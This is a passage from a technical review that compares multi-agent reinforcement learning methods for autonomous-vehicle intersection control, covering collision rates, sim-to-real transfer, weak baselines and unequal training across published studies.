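The figure covers all vehicles, so some of the crashes may have involved only human-driven cars, for example when one braked and another ran into the back of it. No other controller was tested against the same manoeuvres, so the test does not show how many of the crashes a better policy could have prevented. The test also understates the effect on traffic, because it counted every vehicle as having crossed, including those that collided. On a real road, the wrecks would have blocked the intersection.

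The results for the high-demand scenario also differ from those of the main test, where demand was high too but the completion rate was 97.53% and the average time was 35.28 seconds. Fan and colleagues do not explain the difference. The average times would match if the vehicles that failed to finish in the main test had each finished after about seven minutes, so the slowest vehicles could account for the entire difference in average time.

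### Tracking errors in simulation and on small vehicles

SIGN-MAPPO's tests include neither tracking errors nor brake faults. Few studies of learned intersection control seem to add tracking errors directly, by making simulated vehicles miss their target speeds or entry times by a known amount. Lifshits and colleagues, for example, increased the number of controlled vehicles in MAPS from three to five but did not change how well each one followed its commands.

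This leaves a common argument for learning largely untested. Li and colleagues, who developed D-HAL, write that deviations can force an optimisation-based controller to reschedule, and that learned controllers are more flexible. A policy that decides again every tenth of a second can respond to a late vehicle, but its training may not have included one, and a scheduler can also recalculate. A simple, direct test would be to multiply each vehicle's commanded acceleration by a random factor, widen the factor's range step by step in the same traffic, and record when collisions begin to rise.

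Hoysal G and Tallapragada came close to such a test with physical robots, but they varied the safety buffer rather than the error itself. The robots were 10 centimetres long, and their position errors, including the effect of radio delay, reached 7.5 centimetres. The buffer was therefore 15 centimetres, one and a half times the length of a robot. The researchers also limited the robots to 0.25 metres per second, although they could reach 0.4, because the robots tracked their paths better at lower speeds. Poor tracking therefore added delay by requiring both wider gaps and slower driving.

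Physical vehicles introduce many errors at once. Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, ran the same learned policies in three settings. The policies, trained with MAPPO on a simulated intersection with four cars, set each car's speed and steering. The tests used three cars on a larger map with an intersection, a ring road and ramps:

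- In the original simulation, simple equations moved the cars, and every command took effect immediately and exactly.
- In the digital twin, a more detailed simulation of the laboratory, the car model came from recorded driving and included imperfect sensors and motors. A trajectory follower, a controller that keeps a car on its planned path, carried out the policy's plan.
- In the laboratory, the same follower drove physical cars at 1:18 scale, and a ceiling camera measured their positions.

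Each setting had 27 runs of 18 seconds, from three trained policies, three starting arrangements and three repetitions.

| Setting | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Standard deviation | Distance outside the lane per 100 m | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | 0.37 | 1.33 | 46.0 m | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 2.80 | 38.8 m | 0.77 m/s |
| Small physical cars | 4.49 | 6.26 | 41.1 m | 0.73 m/s |

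The collision rate was about 12 times as high on the physical cars as in the original simulation. The physical cars collided 4.49 times per 100 metres, or about once every 22 metres (100 car lengths). Three cars cover about 40 metres in a run, so the averages correspond to roughly 4 collisions in total in the original simulation, 24 in the digital twin and 48 on the physical cars. The rise from the original simulation to the digital twin is fairly clear, but the results varied so much between runs that the further rise to the physical cars could partly be chance.

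The causes are harder to separate because Beerwerth and colleagues changed the car model, added sensor and motor errors, and added the trajectory follower between the original simulation and the digital twin. The policies had not been trained with the follower, which reduced the distance driven outside the lane even as collisions increased. The digital twin and the laboratory use the same follower, so comparing these two is the better way to see the effect of real hardware.

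The policies also drove poorly in every setting, with the cars outside their lanes for about 40% of the distance. A better policy might lose less performance when transferred to hardware. But Beerwerth and colleagues used three cars because five had collided often in early trials, so the published rate comes from the easier case. Cars this small and slow also respond differently from full-size ones.

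A safety filter may make the move to hardware easier. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) tested learned policies on 1:10-scale cars on miniature highways. They measured radio delays of 10 to 20 milliseconds between the cars, but trained the policies with longer, varying delays because they expected 50 to 200 milliseconds on public networks. With this training and a control-barrier filter that widens its margins to allow for old data, the cars had no collisions, even with two obstacles on the track. Without the filter, they had one to three collisions in each setting.

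In simulated highway tests with a fixed delay of two steps, Smith and colleagues report 2 collisions with both the filter and delay training, 15 with only the filter, and 42 with only delay training. The filter prevented more collisions than delay training did, but it worked much better with a policy trained on delayed information. Vehicles on a highway mostly travel in the same direction, so the gaps between them change little during a delay of a few tenths of a second. The tests do not cover crossing paths, where the same delay can change which vehicle reaches the conflict point first.

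## Comparing the algorithm families under the same conditions

To compare algorithm families fairly, researchers would have to change only the algorithm and keep the intersection, traffic, observations, rewards and amount of training the same. Most of the studies above instead test a new method against older ones, and the new method usually performs better. Some of the results contradict one another. Guo and colleagues' QMIX vehicles had fewer collisions than their PPO vehicles, while MAPS, which learns with PPO, had fewer collisions than a QMIX method. A few studies come closer to a fair comparison.

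### SAC and MAPPO on a shared platform

*OpenCDA-MARL* (2026) presents a CARLA benchmark for comparing algorithm families under the same conditions. It includes multi-agent versions of DQN, PPO, TD3 and SAC (MADQN, MAPPO, MATD3 and MASAC), all with centralised training and decentralised execution. Each vehicle observes up to 43 numbers, including predicted times to collision, and a network with memory summarises the surrounding traffic. The reward encourages vehicles to slow down when a neighbour is at risk. MASAC had a 100% success rate in light traffic and still performed strongly at 300 vehicles per hour, far better than hand-written rules.

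The setting of 300 vehicles per hour, which the study calls heavy congestion, probably applies to each entry lane or starting point, not to the whole intersection. RADAR Lab's *Benchmark Comparison API*, from the University of Arizona group behind the benchmark, gives an expected throughput of 30 to 35 vehicles a minute, or 1,800 to 2,100 an hour, at a setting of only 200 per hour.

TD3, MAPPO, DQN and SAC may not have had equal inputs or tuning. RADAR Lab's *OpenCDA-MARL Cooperative Intersection Benchmark Dataset* (2025) contains a 12-lane map, traffic recordings for 100 to 500 vehicles per hour, and trained networks. Four of the networks use TD3, and their file names suggest inputs of 8, 43 or 44 numbers. Two use MAPPO, one uses DQN and one uses SAC. According to RADAR Lab's *MARL Training Infrastructure*, TD3 is the primary algorithm. The TD3 policy network has layers of up to 1,024 units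 and can choose any speed up to 65 kilometres per hour. The DQN has layers of 64 and 32 units and chooses from a short list of speeds.

These are the software's defaults, and the published runs may have used other settings. If the runs did use the defaults, a poor result for MADQN could come from its small network rather than from Q-learning. Extra tuning is less likely to explain MASAC's success, since TD3 seems to have received most of the tuning.

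*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared SAC and MAPPO on the same platform. Each vehicle followed a fixed route and chose only its target speed, with no rule to enforce right of way or prevent collisions. Every test replayed the same traffic. Wang and colleagues trained three policies per algorithm, then repeated the whole experiment with the same configuration. The table gives shares of vehicles, averaged over three policies.

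| Algorithm | Arrived | Collided | Neither | Arrivals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 68.6% | 31.4% | 0% | 1,692 |
| SAC, repeated | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% | 1,674 |
| MAPPO | 55.4% | 42.5% | 2.1% | 1,417 |
| MAPPO, repeated | 42.1% | 23.3% | 34.6% | 1,066 |

The repeated MAPPO runs had a lower collision rate than SAC, but a third of their vehicles neither arrived nor collided. Their arrival rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. One of the three policies may have learned to keep nearly all its vehicles standing still, which would explain both figures. In that case, about 63% of the other two policies' vehicles would have arrived and 35% would have collided, slightly worse than SAC. In the original runs, SAC's collision rate was 11 percentage points lower than MAPPO's, a gap much larger than the variation between policies. SAC was therefore safer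 and more reliable than MAPPO in this test.

All these collision rates are extremely high, probably in large part because the vehicles observed too little. Each vehicle's observation included its own position, heading and route and the distance to the car in front, but Wang and colleagues list nothing about crossing traffic. The vehicles therefore had to learn when to cross without observing the cars they might hit. *OpenCDA-MARL* uses a larger observation that includes predicted collisions, so its better result for SAC doesn't conflict with this one.

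Wang and colleagues' own method, PCMA-SAC, gives vehicles from different directions different weights for efficiency and safety. Its basic form did about as well as SAC. A version that pushed the weights of the two groups further apart reduced collisions to 23.3%. Much of that gain in safety came from accepting more delay, as arrivals per hour fell by 29% and the share of vehicles that arrived stayed at 68%.

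Better information doesn't always improve safety much. *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving with Infrastructure Perception* (2026) compared vehicles with and without data from roadside equipment, using identical rewards and policy architectures. Connected vehicles finished their trips 11% faster, even with a 200-millisecond communication delay. The share of routes they completed without a collision was only 0.43% higher, at 99%, because the unconnected vehicles already completed nearly all of their routes without one.

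### DQN and DDPG against a near-optimal solution

Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, controlled conditions more tightly by simplifying the task. Only one vehicle learns. It drives straight across an intersection, choosing one of nine accelerations four times a second. Four other vehicles move at constant speed, and one to four of them cross its path.

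They compared four methods with nearly identical networks:

- DQN works as described earlier.
- D-DDPG is a version of DDPG that chooses from the nine accelerations instead of a continuous range.
- Fitted value iteration (FVI) learns the value of each state, then uses a model of the traffic to look one step ahead.
- Rollout classification policy iteration (RCPI) uses the model to try each acceleration and follow its current policy to the end of the run. It then trains the network to pick whichever acceleration gave the best result.

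Xie and Liu trained each method from five random seeds and kept the best network from each run. They tested these networks on 4,000 starting states. For comparison, a slow optimiser searched for the best sequence of accelerations from each state and always found one that avoided a collision. The gap below is the difference between a method's average discounted reward and the optimiser's. The drop is how much reward a method lost between its best point and the end of training, as a percentage of the absolute value of the optimiser's score.

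| Method | Collisions, all runs | Collisions, four conflicting vehicles | Gap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPI | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.55 | 0.4% |
| D-DDPG | 0.13% | 0.40% | 9.92 | 95% |
| FVI | 0.10% | 0.38% | 20.98 | 36% |
| DQN | 0.40% | 1.06% | 18.40 | 11% |

With 20,000 test runs per method, these percentages correspond to 1, 26, 20 and 79 collisions. The difference between D-DDPG and FVI could easily be due to chance, but DQN had about three times as many collisions as D-DDPG. DQN's gap also grew fastest as more vehicles crossed its path.

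Xie and Liu attribute RCPI's accuracy to its training targets, which it calculates by adding up the rewards along a complete simulated run. The other three methods rely partly on a network's estimate of the next state's value, and errors in those estimates accumulate. In D-DDPG, errors in the actor and critic can also reinforce each other, which may be why its driving became much worse late in training.

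RCPI's advantage would probably shrink with several learning vehicles. Its simulated runs are exact only because the other cars never change speed. If those cars were learning too, RCPI would need to predict their future policies, and its targets would contain errors.

The collision rates are useful only for ranking the methods. The simulation treats vehicles as points and counts a collision only when two come within half a metre of each other. Real cars are nearly 2 metres wide and would have touched much sooner. Xie and Liu don't report delay. Their reward combines speed with distance from other cars, so a large gap in reward between methods could mean slow driving, close passes or both.

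However, the learned policies need much less computing time than the reference optimiser. The optimiser took about 370 seconds to plan one crossing, while DQN, D-DDPG and RCPI took about 0.05 milliseconds per decision.

### PPO against TD3 and DQN

*COIN*'s tests include simple versions of TD3 and PPO, with each vehicle learning independently in the same 30-vehicle traffic. Wizwand's *Multi-agent Navigation on Intersection environment 30 initialized agents*, a leaderboard that lists the results, gives these figures:

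| Algorithm | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Steps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent TD3 | 72.7% | 21.8% | 5.6% | 469 |
| Independent PPO | 70.0% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 589 |

PPO had fewer collisions, but its trips took about 25% longer and about 4% of its vehicles had none of the three outcomes in the table, so neither algorithm is clearly better. The pattern was similar at a roundabout, where *COIN* had the best results. Independent TD3 came second for arrivals, and CoPO, which builds on PPO, came second for avoiding collisions. These results differ from Wang and colleagues' test, in which the off-policy method did better on both measures. The two studies used different simulators and observations, and *COIN*'s vehicles also had to steer.

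*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection* (Gujgiczer and Szabó, 2026) compares DQN and PPO at a HighwayEnv intersection where one road has priority. It also compares one learning vehicle with four that share a policy and an average reward. However, the single learner drove among at least ten simulated human drivers, while the four learners drove with no other traffic, so any difference between their results could come from the traffic.

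The DQN and PPO agents were also trained under different conditions. The DQN agents trained for 39,000 steps and the PPO agents for 30,000. The PPO agents later received random destinations, different reward values and a larger network. These changes are reasonable ways to improve a controller, but they make it impossible to attribute a difference in the final results to PPO alone.

The single DQN vehicle learned to cross as fast as it could regardless of other traffic, and sometimes avoided a crash only because another driver braked. The reward helps explain this. Each step at high speed earned up to 1 point and a collision lost 5, so at five decisions per second, one second of fast driving could earn back the penalty for a crash. The discount factor was also lower at this rate, 0.9 instead of the 0.95 used at one decision per second. A crash two seconds ahead therefore counted for only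 35% of its penalty, compared with 90% at the slower rate. Because the decision rate and discount factor changed together, comparing the two rates doesn't isolate the effect of either.

### Performance at unfamiliar intersections

The algorithm that performs best at one intersection may not do so at another. *IntersectionZoo* reports tests of PPO and DDPG on simulated intersections with traffic lights, 282 in Salt Lake City and 621 in Atlanta. The learned policy adjusted vehicles' speeds to reduce emissions. A third of the vehicles were connected. The policy received a description of each intersection as input, which should help it adapt to different intersections.

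The baseline was a model of human driving. If a policy reduced throughput at an intersection, IntersectionZoo set the policy's emission benefit there to zero, so policies couldn't score well by holding traffic back.

DDPG and PPO often failed to improve on human driving, even in the city where they had trained. DDPG succeeded more often than PPO, but both did worse in Atlanta than in Salt Lake City. Policies trained in Salt Lake City also performed poorly when IntersectionZoo tested them in Atlanta. In a further test, the policies faced new combinations of familiar features, such as road and traffic conditions, and human driving was better in almost every case.

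The benchmark measures emissions and throughput rather than collisions, so its results can't be used to rank the algorithms by safety. They suggest that a small lead at one intersection is weak evidence for choosing an algorithm, because performance can vary by much more than that between intersections.

### Results from all the studies

The table below collects results from this and earlier sections. The last two columns give the method's result first, then the comparator's. Where a study does not report delay, the table gives the closest available measure.

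| Study and method | Family | Simulator and vehicles controlled | Comparator | Collisions | Delay or closest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues, DQN, clear left turn | Value-based | SUMO, 1 | Time-to-collision rule | 0.01% / 0% of runs | 5.4 / 7.6 s to cross |
| Gunarathna and colleagues, Q-learning, medium traffic | Value-based | SMARTS, all | Linear programming with the same schedule | Not reported | 92.8 / 94.9 s travel time |
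| Guo and colleagues, modified QMIX, light traffic | Value-based | SUMO, 8 | PPO | 0 / 4 per episode | 13.5 / 10.5 m/s |
| Xie and Liu, DQN | Value-based | Custom, 1 | D-DDPG | 0.40% / 0.13% of runs | Not reported |
| Lifshits and colleagues, MAPS | On-policy | HighwayEnv, 3 | QMIXwD | 0% / 31% of episodes | 7.8 / 13.2 s to cross |
| Yu and colleagues, MAPPO with pre-training | On-policy | CARLA, 3 | Autoware, one vehicle | 0.02% / 5.31% of episodes failed | 5.25 / 5.77 s to cross |
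| Fan and colleagues, SIGN-MAPPO | On-policy | SUMO, half of 90 | First-come-first-served | 0.10% / 1.17% of vehicles | 42 / 77 s, unfinished trips counted as 300 s |
| Wang and colleagues, MAPPO, original runs | On-policy | CARLA, all | SAC | 42.5% / 31.4% of vehicles | 1,417 / 1,692 arrivals per hour |
| Guillen-Perez and Cano, adv.RAIM with 5G delays | Off-policy actor-critic | SUMO, all | Adaptive signals | 49.9 / 0, unit not stated | 5.1 / 35.0 s lost |
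| Liu and colleagues, MA-GA-DDPG | Off-policy actor-critic | Based on HighwayEnv, 4 | MADDPG | 14% / 56% of episodes failed | Not reported |
| *COIN* | Off-policy actor-critic | MetaDrive, 30 at the start | Independent TD3 | 3.9% / 21.8% of vehicles | 510 / 469 steps per completed trip |

The two figures in a cell usually come from the same traffic, so readers can compare them, with the reservations given for each study. Figures in different rows are rarely comparable, even when the studies use the same simulator. The four SUMO studies, for example, report collisions per run, per episode, per vehicle and without a stated unit.

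Converting the collision rates to the same unit makes them only slightly easier to compare. *COIN* reports a rate of 3.9% of vehicles, or about 0.6 two-car crashes per 30 vehicles. If those crashes were independent, about 45% of 30-vehicle groups would have at least one, compared with the 14% of episodes that failed under MA-GA-DDPG. This doesn't make *COIN* the more dangerous method, because its vehicles drove in much denser traffic and had to steer for themselves.

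Of the studies in different rows, MAPS and MA-GA-DDPG have the most similar conditions. Both used versions of HighwayEnv, controlled three or four vehicles and counted outcomes by episode. In MAPS, the controlled vehicles drove among cars moving at constant speed, in layouts used for training, whereas in MA-GA-DDPG they drove among simulated human drivers. MA-GA-DDPG also counted an episode as failed if a vehicle didn't arrive in time.

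Only four rows in the table compare one family with another. QMIX beat PPO in Guo and colleagues' study, but a PPO-based method beat a form of QMIX in Lifshits and colleagues'. D-DDPG had fewer collisions than DQN, and SAC had fewer than MAPPO. D-DDPG and SAC are both off-policy actor-critic methods, so their results are some evidence in favour of that family, but one of those tests had a single learner and in the other the vehicles couldn't observe crossing traffic.

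### Weak baselines

The measured saving depends strongly on the baseline. Gunarathna and colleagues' controller reduced average travel time by 61% in medium traffic compared with traffic-responsive signals, but it was only about 2% faster than linear programming with the same schedule. Almost all of the saving over signals therefore came from removing the signals and scheduling vehicles better, rather than from learning.

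Comparing against fixed-time lights inflates the time saving further. adv.RAIM saved 65 to 75 seconds per vehicle compared with fixed-time signals, but only 30 seconds compared with adaptive ones. Switching to adaptive signals would therefore achieve more than half of the saving over fixed-time lights without adv.RAIM.

Hand-written driving rules can be weak baselines for safety. RADAR Lab expects 3% to 7% of the rule-based vehicles in its benchmark to collide in light traffic and 15% to 25% in heavy traffic. The heavy-traffic preset also makes the rules less cautious by cutting one safety margin from 4 seconds to 2. If the published tests used these presets, part of MASAC's lead in busy traffic may come from the change in the rules. A reservation system would be a much harder baseline to beat because it would have no collisions if vehicles kept to their slots.

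Many of the largest savings in delay are therefore due to weak baselines. Weak baselines cannot explain why learned methods rank differently from study to study, because those rankings compare learned methods with each other.

### Unequal training

Much of the disagreement over QMIX and PPO probably comes from differences in training length, since Lifshits and colleagues trained QMIXwD for only about a thirtieth as many steps as Guo and colleagues used for their QMIX vehicles. MAPS and QMIXwD trained for the same number of episodes, so the test shows that MAPS learned faster, but not which method would drive better after full training.

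Methods given the same number of network updates can need very different amounts of simulation. Xie and Liu gave every method 2.5 million updates. DQN takes one simulated step per update, so it needed about 2.5 million steps. RCPI simulates complete runs for all nine accelerations in every state it trains on, so it used about 38 billion steps, roughly 15,000 times as many. That may be feasible in a simple simulator but would not be in CARLA.

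The ranking also depends on when training stops. D-DDPG peaked about a third of the way through training and then declined, whereas DQN was still close to its best at the end. Xie and Liu kept the best network from each run, which favoured D-DDPG. Their results imply that the reference score was at least 37 points below zero, since DQN's losses came within 50% of the reference's. On that scale, D-DDPG's final networks would have been about 45 points from the reference and DQN's about 22. DQN would have come out ahead without separate validation runs to choose the best network.

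Giving every algorithm the same number of episodes puts on-policy methods at a disadvantage, because they reuse their data less. The standard set-up for the on-policy methods Wang and colleagues used goes over each batch four times before discarding it. An off-policy method that draws 256 stored records after every step (the batch size RADAR Lab lists for TD3) uses each record about 256 times. RADAR Lab's *OpenCDA-MARL API Overview* gives a default limit of 500 episodes. If Wang and colleagues kept to that limit, SAC's lead over MAPPO may mean only that SAC learns more from limited data. With a fast simulator that runs many copies of the traffic at once, MAPPO could make up some of the difference by training on more episodes.

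The kind of traffic used in training matters as well as the amount. In *Beyond Rule-Based Agents*, Gui, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle against opponents whose strategies change. It succeeded in 98% of tests at CARLA intersections and in unusual traffic situations, and generalised better than vehicles trained with PPO, DDPG and independent PPO. If those baselines trained against less varied opponents, some of its advantage comes from the training traffic rather than the algorithm.

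### Added safety rules

SIGN-MAPPO, MA-GA-DDPG and the controllers from Gunarathna et al. and Guo et al. rely partly on fixed rules or a conventional schedule, whereas MAPS, *COIN* and the policies tested by Wang et al. do not.

Rules clearly account for part of the difference in safety, but not for every strong result. *COIN* prevented most of its collisions by improving only the critic, and in the tests by Leng and colleagues, attention alone made SAC much safer.

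The two studies that used MAPPO and counted collisions per vehicle show how much these choices can matter. The collision rate was 0.10% for SIGN-MAPPO, whose vehicles observe crossing traffic, exchange intentions and obey an arbitration rule, and 42.5% in Wang and colleagues' original runs, whose vehicles did none of these. The traffic and simulators also differed, so the 400-fold difference can't be attributed to these additions alone. Still, it is far larger than the difference between MAPPO and SAC on Wang and colleagues' platform, where the rates were 42.5% and 31.4%.
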